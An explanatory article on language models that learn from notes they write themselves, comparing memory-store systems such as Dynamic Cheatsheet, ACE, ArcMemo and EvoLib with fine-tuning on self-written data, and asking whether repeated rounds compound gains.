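# Language models that learn from their own notes, and whether the gains compound

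## What does it mean for a language model to learn from its own notes?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. People use such models to answer questions, write software and operate websites. A model doing this work can also write notes for itself or its successor to use later, such as a lesson from a failed attempt, a summary of a long document, a strategy or a set of practice questions. The model can then read the notes again, or its developers can train it on them. Researchers have measured gains from both methods, but it is harder to say what happens when the cycle repeats many times.

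### What a model keeps and what it loses

A language model stores its lasting knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the others. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well.

The context window is the text a model can read at one time while producing an answer, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents a user has added. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, put the largest windows at one to two million tokens (words or fragments of words). Two million tokens is about 25 novels. Text in the window can change the model's behavior immediately, but it has no effect once it leaves the window.

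Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. A company might fine-tune a model on several thousand good replies to customers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular variant that needs less computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times without needing example answers. Something scores the attempts, and training uses those scores as its signal to make the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview show about AI, explained in June 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that coding suits this method well because a developer can set a thousand agents on the same missing feature, each with its own identical copy of the software. The method is harder to apply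 to elections or court cases, which nobody can rerun a thousand times.

All this training normally happens before release. The developer then freezes the weights, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. When a session ends, the text in the context window is lost, and the next session starts with the same weights and an empty window. Some products seem to remember their users because they save text in a separate database and show it to the model again. Transformer compares this to the way the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, tattoos clues on himself.

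One reason not to let the weights change during use is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill when new training overwrites it. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large models. Another reason is that malicious users could teach a model whatever they chose if it updated on every piece of feedback. Trust is a third reason. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that businesses rely on static weights because a model that worked yesterday should work today. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) goes further, arguing that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is lost certification and that computing time matters less. Benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all apply to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights leaves them describing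 a model no longer in use.

### One failed login, two routes

Suppose a company asks an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, to download last month's invoice from a supplier's website. The agent opens the invoices page, gets an error, tries a few other links and gives up. Before the session ends, it works out that the site shows invoices only to users who have logged in, and it writes a note: "On this supplier's site, log in from the home page before opening invoices."

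In the reading route, software saves that sentence in a memory store, which is a set of files or a database outside the weights. A month later the same job comes up. A retrieval step searches the store, finds the note and copies it into the context window, and the agent logs in first. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the general arrangement as

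$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $I$ for the standing instructions, $o_t$ for what the agent observes at step $t$, and $M$ for the whole memory store. Retrieval selects $m_t$, the part of the store that looks relevant, and the agent draws its action $a_t$ from the probabilities $\pi_\theta$ that the model assigns given $I$, $o_t$ and $m_t$. Learning changes $M$ but not $\theta$, so if someone deletes the note, the agent loses what it learned. The note can also have no effect while it is in the store, for example because the agent wrote "this site" instead of the supplier's name and the search never matches it.

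The training route uses the note to change the weights. In a simple version, developers run the agent on similar tasks with the note in view, keep the attempts in which it logs in and gets the invoice, and then fine-tune the model on those attempts with the note cut out. They want new weights $\theta'$ for which

$$\pi_{\theta'}(a_t \mid I, o_t) \approx \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

The new model without the note should act as the old model did with it. If this works, the agent logs in without a reminder in its context window. It may also start trying to log in on sites the note never mentioned, which helps if those sites require it but is unhelpful if the agent looks for a login page that doesn't exist. Removing the lesson from the model is much harder than deleting a line from a file.

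An operator can use both routes for the same note, keeping it in the store for now and adding it to the training data for the next run.

### Notes that ended with the task

An early version of the idea used notes only within a single task and kept no memory store. *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes* (Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to pause while reading and write down what followed from the text so far. Given "Alice has the box" and "Alice is at the park", the model can insert "The box is at the park". When it later reads that the key is in the box, it needs only one more short step to locate the key. The usual method at the time, called a scratchpad or chain of thought, put all the reasoning after the text and the question.

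The experiments used GPT-2, a small model even for 2023. After training on stories that needed one or two linked inferences, the plain model answered 37.4% of questions correctly on stories that needed four, compared with 94.2% for the scratchpad version and 97.8% for the Self-Notes version. Most of that gain comes from writing the reasoning down, and only a little from where the model writes it. Self-Notes had a much larger lead over the scratchpad when the models had to track variables through programs of 101 to 200 statements. The plain model scored 24.4%, the scratchpad 11.6% and Self-Notes 85.0%. But the scratchpad version had to copy out the whole program and often exceeded GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, which explains much of the difference. On a test with true-or-false variables, Self-Notes beat the scratchpad by 1.5 points, which is within the spread between training runs.

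In these tests the researchers had also trained the model on correct notes that they supplied. It wrote its own notes at test time, after seeing thousands of good ones. (They tried a version without example notes as well, in which the training data still held the right final answers.)

Self-Notes disappear with the text that the model is reading, so they only have to help with a question a few lines later. The notes in the login example remain after the task ends. These stored lessons have to make sense in a session that has no record of how they came about, and they have to be true of the next task as well as the last. An error in a stored lesson can spoil every task that retrieves it, not just one answer as with a Self-Note.

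### The argument over continual learning

Continual learning means adding knowledge and skill over time without losing what was already learned. Researchers had worked on it for decades, mostly in small models. In 2025 it became part of the public debate about how soon AI could do ordinary jobs.

Patel made the pessimistic case in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and he rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors improved by noticing small things as they worked, but he had no way to make the models better. A model could pick up his taste partway through a session, after he had rewritten a paragraph or two for it, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. He doubted that notes would fix this. He compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending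 each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

The comparison is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words, unlike a lesson such as "log in first." Patel's other example is harder to dismiss because it comes from software, where nearly everything is already text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarizes long sessions, and he found that it would undo an optimization they had worked out together because the reason for it was missing from the summary. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him that the problem is important, according to Transformer.

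People at Anthropic were more optimistic. The publication Transformer quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two, but thought most of the economic value might arrive without one. He noted that a million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. When he said that a lack of learning on the job was not holding coding agents back, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that code is unusual because the codebase is already a written memory of the work, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that this supported his point, because an agent that reads the codebase into its context window gets what a new engineer needs six months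 to absorb.

Amodei and Patel seem to disagree mainly about how much of what a worker learns is, or could be, written down. Amodei heads a company that sells these models and offered no measurements to support his forecast. Patel's evidence is mostly one person's experience with a handful of tasks. They also mean different things by success, so a "satisfying" solution in 2026 and human-level learning in 2032 could both happen. In another essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that companies would soon release a partial version of human-level learning, which would take another five to ten years of work to match people.

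One reader of the 2025 essay replied that models already have the basic means to learn as people do, by noticing what went well and updating on it. The reader argued that models fall short in degree, because they learn less from each example and are worse at telling whether they have succeeded, especially once training optimizes against that judgment. The lessons a model writes for itself depend heavily on its ability to judge its own success. For example, an agent that wrongly believes it downloaded the right invoice will write down the wrong lesson.

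By June 2026 Patel was arguing for the training route. He estimated that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and the model learns nothing from it. He argued that an ever-growing context would not scale to millions of users, and that compressing experience into weights helps a model generalize. He also presented the opposing view that a long enough context window could hold six months of experience on the job, making weight updates unnecessary.

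### What repeated rounds can add up to

Whether gains compound depends on what happens over a series of rounds, not on one improvement from one note. A round is one pass through attempting tasks, writing notes and updating the memory store or the weights. Gains decay when later rounds undo some of the earlier improvement. They level off when each round adds less than the one before and the total approaches a ceiling. They accumulate when each round adds to the gains of the last, and they compound when a better model also makes later rounds more productive.

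Take a first round that adds 6 percentage points to a test score, with each later round adding half as much as the one before. The total after $n$ rounds is

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 12\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^n}\right)$$

which gets ever closer to 12 and never passes it. A model that started at 50% would never reach 62%, even after a thousand rounds. The same first round leads somewhere quite different if the later ones behave differently:

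| Each round's gain, relative to the one before | Points added in rounds 1 to 5 | Total after 5 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 | 11.6 | 12 |
| Equal | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | None |
| 1.2 times | 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4, 12.4 | 44.6 | None |

(A real test stops at 100%, so the last two rows can't continue forever on any one test.)

All three rows start with the same 6 points, so one round isn't enough to distinguish them, and two or three may not be either. On a 500-question test, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is larger than the third-round gain in the halving case.

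A model can also repeat a procedure without building on earlier results. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment, not yet peer reviewed, in which a model edited its own weights directly. The best edit raised its score on unseen math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so none built on the gains from an earlier one.

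Rising gains count as compounding only if the improved model causes the rise. They could also come from spending more computing power on later rounds or supplying better tasks. One way to check would be to have the original and improved models each write notes for the same third model, on the same budget, and see whose notes help more. Recursive self-improvement requires a system to improve its own ability to produce further improvements, over repeated rounds. An agent that has learned to log in is better at fetching invoices, but not obviously better at writing useful notes.

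### Who writes, who judges, who approves

The word "self" in "self-improvement" tends to blur the distinction between three jobs: writing the notes, judging the outcome and approving the change. In the login example, the agent writes the note. The outcome could be judged by a verifier, which is a check that doesn't depend on the model's own opinion, such as a script that confirms the file is an invoice for the right month. The agent could also judge the outcome itself and report that all went well. The new note could go straight into the memory store, or wait until it passes a test or an employee reads it.

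The model, a program or a person can do each job, more or less independently of who does the other two. SEAL, a 2025 method, has a model write its own training data, but that alone doesn't determine who decides whether the data helped. In the weight-editing experiment, the model made the edits and chose whether to submit them, but it worked from practice problems with graded answers. The researchers also want a person to approve every resulting model, according to The Rio Times.

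## How do notes kept outside the model improve its later work?

After attempting each task, an agent with a memory store judges the result, extracts a lesson and merges it into the store. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the notes that look relevant.

Researchers often test the cycle on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which an agent writes short programs to send email, move files or make payments. Suppose a user asks the agent to split a cable bill with her roommates. The agent finds the bill, divides the total by the number of roommates and sends each of them a payment request, forgetting that the user owes a share too. If a check reports the error, the agent can extract a lesson. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt with the correct lesson, to divide by the number of roommates plus one. To merge it, the agent looks for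 an existing note about bills and revises it or adds a new one. The next request to split a bill should bring the note back into the context window.

The idea goes back to Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues in which an agent writes a reflection on a failed attempt and uses it to plan better. Later systems are designed to write lessons that also help with other tasks.

### A cheatsheet that the model rewrites

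Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model one running document of notes and had it rewrite the document as it worked through a series of questions. They describe the basic version with two equations:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The generator, Gen, reads question $x_i$ and the current notes $M_i$ and produces an answer $\tilde{y}_i$. The curator, Cur, then reads all three and writes the next version of the notes. Both are the same model with different prompts. The curator is meant to save solutions that look correct and reusable, fix or delete entries that turned out to be wrong, and keep the notes short. Neither is given the correct answer, so the curator has to judge whether the generator's answer was right.

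A second version adds retrieval. Before answering, it finds the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, then uses both to update the notes.

The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024. The tests included AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 expert-level science questions. The prompt that holds the notes also contains detailed advice on problem-solving and running Python code, which could raise scores even without notes, so Suzgun and colleagues also ran it with an empty cheatsheet. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a plain prompt, with the empty cheatsheet, and with the retrieval version's notes.

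| Test | Sonnet: plain | Sonnet: empty | Sonnet: notes | GPT-4o: plain | GPT-4o: empty | GPT-4o: notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2020–24 | 6.7 | 30.1 | 40.6 | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Game of 24 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 99.0 |
| Equation balancing | 44.8 | 56.4 | 97.8 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 99.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 59.6 | 60.1 | 68.7 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Physics | 74.0 | 75.6 | 82.0 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 75.2 |
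| Engineering | 61.2 | 57.2 | 67.6 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 51.2 |

On AIME, most of the improvement comes from the prompt. Sonnet gained 23.4 points from the prompt with an empty cheatsheet and another 10.5 with notes. Notes helped GPT-4o answer one more question out of 133. The paper's headline result is that Sonnet more than doubled its AIME 2024 score, from 23.3% to 50.0%, with the basic version. It scored 36.7% with an empty cheatsheet, so the notes added four correct answers on a 30-question exam, and cost kept the researchers from repeating most of their experiments.

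Using more computing power could also explain all of the gain, but there is some evidence that the notes do more than give the model extra attempts. On AIME 2024, Sonnet averaged 1,831 tokens per question with the basic version and 370 with a plain prompt. But when Suzgun and colleagues had Sonnet answer each question three times and took the most common answer, its score stayed at 23.3%.

### Stored programs and general strategies

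GPT-4o's 99% score on Game of 24 comes from one stored program. The puzzle gives four numbers and asks for an arithmetic expression that equals 24. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, one solution is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination, and the curator saved it. GPT-4o then reused much the same code on later puzzles. Sonnet could have done the same, but it kept doing the arithmetic without code and scored 14%.

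In equation balancing, which asks the model to fill in missing operators, both models also found a routine and reused it. But GPT-4o had already reached 88% with the empty cheatsheet, presumably because the prompt encouraged it to use Python, so the stored program mainly saved it from working out the method again each time.

A program like this produces one large gain, after which there is little left to learn. GPT-4o's cheatsheet for Game of 24 changed little after the first few puzzles. The saved code doesn't help with a chemistry question or make the model better at finding the next program.

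The science tests are closer to what people usually mean by learning a strategy. Sonnet's notes for physics and engineering held short reference guides to principles and formulas, and its engineering score was 10.4 points higher with notes than with the empty cheatsheet. On GPQA-Diamond it answered 17 more questions correctly. GPT-4o gained nothing on GPQA-Diamond or engineering, and in physics its notes only brought its score back to about the level of the plain prompt. The basic version of the cheatsheet lowered GPT-4o's engineering score from 51.6% to 44.0%. General strategies can help, but their benefit depends much more on the model than the benefit of a working program, which any model can run.

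Part of that benefit may also come from seeing examples rather than strategies. Suzgun and colleagues pasted similar past questions and answers into the prompt without curating them. On AIME 2020–24, Sonnet scored 39.1% this way and 40.6% with curated notes, a difference of two questions. Curation made a bigger difference on GPQA-Diamond, raising the score from 63.6% to 68.7%.

*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, EvoLib, in which a model stores both reusable pieces of solutions, called skills, and written lessons about common mistakes, called insights. On a set of programming problems, a library with both did better than one with only skills or only insights. The insights were especially useful early on, while the skills gave the model parts it could recombine for harder problems.

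### How rewriting destroys notes

Dynamic Cheatsheet has the model rewrite all of its notes at every update. Zhang and colleagues ran it on AppWorld and observed a failure they call context collapse. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

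Suzgun and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem. Models can read long texts much better than they can reproduce them, and the curator sometimes wrote a line such as "Previous content [...] preserved" instead of copying the old notes. Since the new document replaces the old one, those notes were lost. The researchers suggested keeping the notes in a structured database so that the model wouldn't have to repeat them, but didn't test this.

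ACE, the system in *Agentic Context Engineering*, does something close to this. It stores notes as separate entries, each with an identification number and two counters that track how often the entry helped or misled the agent. The work is split into three roles, which in the main experiments were all played by the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1:

- The Generator attempts the task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
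- The Reflector reads the attempt and its outcome and extracts lessons, going over them up to five times.
- The Curator turns the lessons into a few new entries.

Ordinary code then adds the entries to the store and updates the counters. It also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The model never has to copy out notes to keep them.

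Zhang and colleagues tested this remedy on AppWorld's normal tasks. The agent completed 63.7% of them without notes, 67.3% with a version of ACE that rewrote all its notes, and 76.2% with the version that only added entries. So about 9 of the 12.5 percentage points gained depended on how the system saved its notes. The collapse from 18,282 tokens to 122 is a single case, but this comparison suggests that rewriting also does damage without such a collapse.

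ACE raised the agent's average across AppWorld's four scores, which cover normal and harder tasks, from 42.4% to 59.4% after learning from a separate set of training tasks. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites and tests a single prompt, reached 46.4% after learning from the same tasks. When ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet both learned during the test itself, ACE scored 56.1% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9%. Warming up on the training tasks first raised ACE's score to 59.5%. The separate Reflector and the repeated passes over the training tasks together added only 4.3 points to the average, so a much simpler system without them would have kept most of the gain.

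The notes also helped other models. GPT-5.1's score rose from 54.2% to 65.8% on the normal tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 75.2% to 90.2% on a medical diagnosis test. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model, gained only 2.4 points on a financial test.

Longer notes make each task more expensive to run. In one comparison on 160 AppWorld tasks, the agent read 58.6 million tokens with ACE's notes and 27.5 million without them. Most of this text repeats from one request to the next, so a provider can cache the processed version and charge less for it. OpenAI's system served 91.8% of ACE's input from its cache. Zhang and colleagues say a task like Game of 24 may need only one reusable rule, which would make the rest of the notes redundant.

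### Lessons from failures that looked like successes

Attempts at AppWorld tasks are fairly easy to judge, because a program that calls an app wrongly usually produces an error. ACE could therefore learn from the errors alone. It averaged 57.2% without the correct solutions, only 2.2 points less than with them.

FiNER, a financial test, offers no such help. It asks the model to label figures in company filings with one of 139 categories, and nothing crashes when a label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% with no notes, 78.3% when ACE had learned from training examples with correct answers, and 71.1% when it had learned without them. When ACE learned during the test and never saw the answers, the score fell to 67.3%, so the notes did more harm than good. Dynamic Cheatsheet did even worse with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, taking it from 66.6% to 55.8%.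 (Missing answers aren't always fatal. On Formula, a test of financial calculations, ACE gained 15.5 points without them.)

Zhang and colleagues also instructed ACE's Reflector to write harmful lessons at regular intervals. A harmful lesson at every fifth step lowered the FiNER score from 78.3% to 76.1%. When every lesson was harmful, the score fell to 66.7%, the only case in which it was lower than that of the model without notes. They take this as evidence that ACE tolerates noise.

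But taking away the correct answers lowered the score by 7.2 points, more than three times as much as sabotaging every fifth lesson. The sabotage probably did less harm because the sound lessons around it drew on correct answers. A model that misunderstands a category and grades its own work will keep making the same mistake, and each repetition will look like confirmation. ACE's counters could help filter out misleading entries, but they depend on the same judgment, and the paper doesn't test the filter separately. It also proposes checking for contradictions and pruning outdated entries, but doesn't test either.

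Weaker models have a related problem, because they produce few correct solutions to save. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 with an empty cheatsheet and 13.3% with notes. The difference is only two questions on a 30-question exam, but GPT-4o-mini's GPQA-Diamond score didn't improve either. They report that DeepSeek R1 and o1 also gained little, and they attribute this to a limited ability to produce reliable strategies. They also mention the models' long, wordy solutions, which seem a more plausible cause in models built for reasoning.

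### Finding a note that fits

A true lesson can still be harmful if it appears at the wrong time. When Suzgun and colleagues tested the simplest kind of memory, which keeps every earlier question and answer in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 fell from 20.0% to 13.3%. Sonnet scored 26.7%, compared with 50.0% when it used curated notes.

Retrieving only similar cases doesn't always improve later work. Xu and colleagues tested ExpRAG, which saves past attempts and retrieves them for later tasks. On PDDL, a set of planning tasks, the agent succeeded 62.8% of the time without memory and 39.4% with ExpRAG. Suzgun and colleagues likewise blame poorly chosen examples for some of GPT-4o's losses on GPQA-Diamond.

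Problems with notes often begin when the agent writes them. One of the AppWorld prompts in Zhang and colleagues' appendix includes advice to put March files in a Rome folder and April files in a Santorini folder when organizing files by date. This was presumably right for one user's vacation photos, but a search for notes on organizing files will also find it when another user asks, and it will be wrong for their files.

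Ho, Si and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *ArcMemo* by storing concepts instead of cases. They worked with ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One puzzle might require counting objects, drawing a column for each and sorting the columns. A note describing that whole procedure will rarely fit another puzzle, so ArcMemo stores the parts separately, written like small functions with inputs and outputs. The sorting concept, for example, takes the sorting rule as an input, which lets the same note cover sorting by height or by color. A reasoning model then explores which concepts might combine to explain a new puzzle.

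On 100 puzzles, o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 55.2% without notes and 59.3% with ArcMemo. A fixed cheatsheet in the style of Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 57.7%. Scores without notes varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so these differences are small. Choosing which notes to show seems to matter, because the score dropped to 55.2% when Ho and colleagues put all of them in the prompt. With two retries per puzzle, however, choosing notes raised the score by less than one point. The researchers suggest that a model with more attempts can rediscover what the notes contain.

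ArcMemo's main result is also weak evidence about notes drawn from a model's own experience, because the memory began with concepts taken from 160 solutions written by people and stayed fixed during the main test. In a separate experiment with a looser note format, Ho and colleagues had the system add lessons from its own solutions after every ten puzzles. The score fell from 56.7% to 56.0% without retries and rose from 67.7% to 70.0% with two retries. They read the gain as a sign that new solutions lead to notes that help with other puzzles. They may be right, but a difference of two puzzles out of 100 is within the normal variation between runs.

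The researchers also checked by hand whether the notes could explain the successes. When both systems showed the model all their notes, ArcMemo and the cheatsheet each solved five puzzles that the other missed. ArcMemo had relevant notes for all five of its puzzles, while the cheatsheet had them for only two. The cheatsheet's other three successes were probably luck, though anyone comparing only total scores would have attributed them to memory.

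ArcMemo reduces the judging problem by testing a proposed rule on the example grids before learning from it. Ho and colleagues say some such feedback is necessary because the memory would otherwise carry mistakes forward. They leave learning from failed attempts to future work.

### Deciding which notes to keep

EvoLib tries to do without outside feedback by estimating how useful each note is. It attempts each task several times, with a different selection of notes each time, and the model scores the results itself. For programs, the model writes tests and counts how many the program passes. For math, it takes a majority vote among the answers, and for tasks with many steps, it estimates how many of the goals the agent has met.

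The system then compares attempts that used a note with attempts that didn't. For note $z$ on task $x$, Xu and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{FutureIG}(z \mid x) = \log(\text{average score with } z) - \log(\text{average score without } z)$$

IG stands for information gain. Suppose two attempts with the login note score 0.9 and 0.7, and two attempts without it score 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so the note's information gain is $\log(0.8/0.4) = \log 2$, or about 0.69. The gain is zero for a note that makes no difference and negative for a harmful one. EvoLib averages these values over all the tasks on which it has used the note, and it shows high-scoring notes more often. It also adds to a skill's score if the attempt that produced the skill scored above average. EvoLib never has to delete old notes, because weak ones appear less and less.

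When a new note closely resembles an existing one, the model merges the two. Merging is also a form of rewriting, and Xu and colleagues warn that repeated rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. For example, "Log in before opening invoices on this supplier's site" could become "always log in first." In their experiments, though, merging improved the results, especially as the library grew. Merging probably does less harm than context collapse because a bad merge damages only one entry.

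EvoLib raised o4-mini's score on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament from 57.0% to 77.4%. Most of that gain came from making more attempts, since the model scored 74.2% without a library when it used the same budget to make independent attempts and picked the one it rated highest. The system also went over the same problems repeatedly, so the result doesn't show how well the notes would work on new ones. The PDDL result is more informative because the agent saw each task only once. Its success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.8%, while Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 65.0%.

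The self-written scores were almost perfect on PDDL but much less reliable on programming. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical coding problems, a correct program had only a 67% chance of scoring higher than an incorrect one, compared with 50% for guessing. EvoLib still raised GPT-4o from 29.7% to 40.8%, compared with 37.2% for independent attempts with the same kind of scoring. Xu and colleagues credit the averaging, since one misjudged attempt has little effect on a note's weight. But averaging can't remove an error the model makes every time, and they acknowledge that the method works best when checking a solution is easier than finding one.

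Other systems add an update gate, a test that a note must pass before it enters or replaces part of the store. Mistake Notebook Learning keeps a note only if results improve on a batch of problems. This measures what the operator cares about, as long as the results come from a sound check. But a small batch can improve by chance, and running the problems again takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues report that GEPA, which also tests its changes before accepting them, read 204 million tokens while learning AppWorld, 139 million of them to test candidate prompts. ACE, which has no such test, read 39 million in all.

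SelfMem has the model write its own tests of the memory. These tests should catch a rewrite that drops important details, because the model can no longer answer questions about them. They are less likely to catch a false lesson, since a model that has accepted the lesson will probably write a test that contains the same error. RSIAgent has the agent review old advice before it promotes an update. This could stop the agent from keeping the login note after the supplier changes its website, but only if the agent recognizes that the note is out of date.

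*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise both its notes and the procedure for writing and organizing them. The notes range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The paper reports higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts.

The following table compares results from Suzgun et al., Zhang et al., Ho et al. and Xu et al. For ACE, it uses the run without a warm-up. The last column gives the gain in points, first over the plain model or agent and then over the best alternative in the same experiment.

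| System and test | What decides which notes stay or get used | No notes | Best alternative | With the system | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet: Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond | The model's judgment when it rewrites the store | 59.6% | 63.6% (uncurated past answers) | 68.7% | 9.1 and 5.1 |
| ACE: DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld | Lessons from program errors, which code merges as separate entries | 42.4% | 51.9% (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | 56.1% | 13.7 and 4.2 |
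| ArcMemo: o4-mini on ARC-AGI-1 | A reasoning model that selects concepts for each puzzle | 55.2% | 57.7% (fixed cheatsheet) | 59.3% | 4.2 and 1.7 |
| EvoLib: o4-mini on tournament math | Measured usefulness, using the model's own scores | 57.0% | 74.2% (independent attempts) | 77.4% | 20.4 and 3.2 |
| EvoLib: o4-mini on PDDL | The same | 62.8% | 65.0% (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | 72.8% | 10.0 and 7.8 |

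The models and tests differ too much to rank the systems, but each system's advantage over the best alternative is smaller than its advantage over a plain model. In the tournament result, it is less than a sixth as large. Papers on memory tend to emphasize the advantage over a plain model, but the advantage over the best alternative is a better measure of what a new way of keeping notes contributes.

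### Anthropic's "dreaming"

AI companies have begun to sell this kind of memory. Anthropic's announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 19, 2026) introduced dreaming, a feature for developers who run agents on its Claude models. Agents on the service could already save notes as they worked. Dreaming runs on a schedule between sessions. It looks for patterns in the records of past sessions and the existing memory stores, then adds to the stored memories and reorganizes them.

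Dreaming reads the sessions of many agents, so it can find things that no single agent would notice. Anthropic mentions recurring mistakes, methods that several agents arrive at separately, and preferences that members of a team share. A recurring mistake is a good candidate for a note if something identifies it as a mistake. A method that many agents share may be good, or it may be a bad habit they share because they run on the same model.

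Developers can let dreaming update the memory automatically or review the changes first. The announcement describes no option for controlling how it finds patterns. Reorganizing a memory store carries the same risk of losing detail that Zhang and colleagues found on AppWorld, and the developer's review is the only safeguard Anthropic describes. The feature launched as a research preview, and developers had to request access.

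The same announcement introduced outcomes, a separate feature that handles the judging step. A developer describes what success looks like, and a grader with its own context window checks the agent's work against that description without seeing the agent's reasoning. Anthropic says that outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points in its own tests, but gives no comparable figure for dreaming.

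The only figure for dreaming comes from Harvey, a customer that uses the service for legal drafting. According to Anthropic, completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. The claim comes without a starting rate, the number of tasks or a comparison with ordinary memory. Because a completion rate can't exceed 100%, Harvey's agents must have been finishing fewer than about 17% of these tasks before. The lessons they remembered included ways around problems with particular file types and tools, similar to the note about logging in before opening the invoices.

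## How can a model train itself on notes it has written?

A note in a memory store helps only when the model reads it again. Fine-tuning can make knowledge last without rereading, but fine-tuning on the original document alone teaches the model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on short passages and then asked it questions without showing it the passages. Its score rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. When they added notes that the model had written about each passage, the score rose to 39.7%, and when they first trained the model to write better notes, it reached 47.0%.

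The notes held little that the model couldn't have worked out from the passage. Earlier research at Stanford suggests why they helped anyway.

### Why restating a text helps a model store it

Well-known subjects appear in many forms in a model's original training data. Linear algebra, for example, is covered in textbooks, lecture notes, forum discussions and computer code. But a company's internal manual may exist in only one form, and models learn poorly from a single statement of a fact. After training on "A is B", a model often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse.

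*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), by Zitong Yang, Neil Band and colleagues, proposed using a language model to expand a small collection of documents into a large and varied one. The model meant to learn the material then trains on the expanded collection by predicting the next token, as it did in its original training. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes the method and its results in detail.

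In a method called EntiGraph, a model first lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places and ideas. It then takes pairs and triples of entities and writes about how they relate in that document. Thirty entities make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the model has many different combinations to write about.

Yang and his co-authors started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo expanded them to 455 million tokens, 350 times the original. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, then trained on the result, along with some general text to limit forgetting. The model was tested from memory on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals, with four options each. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%.

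Training on the original texts alone left Llama below 39.5%. Yang suggests that heavy training on a narrow collection may have harmed its general command of English. Repeatedly rephrasing the texts in three styles also worked much less well than EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens because the extra text added so little. With EntiGraph, each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points, up to the full 455 million tokens.

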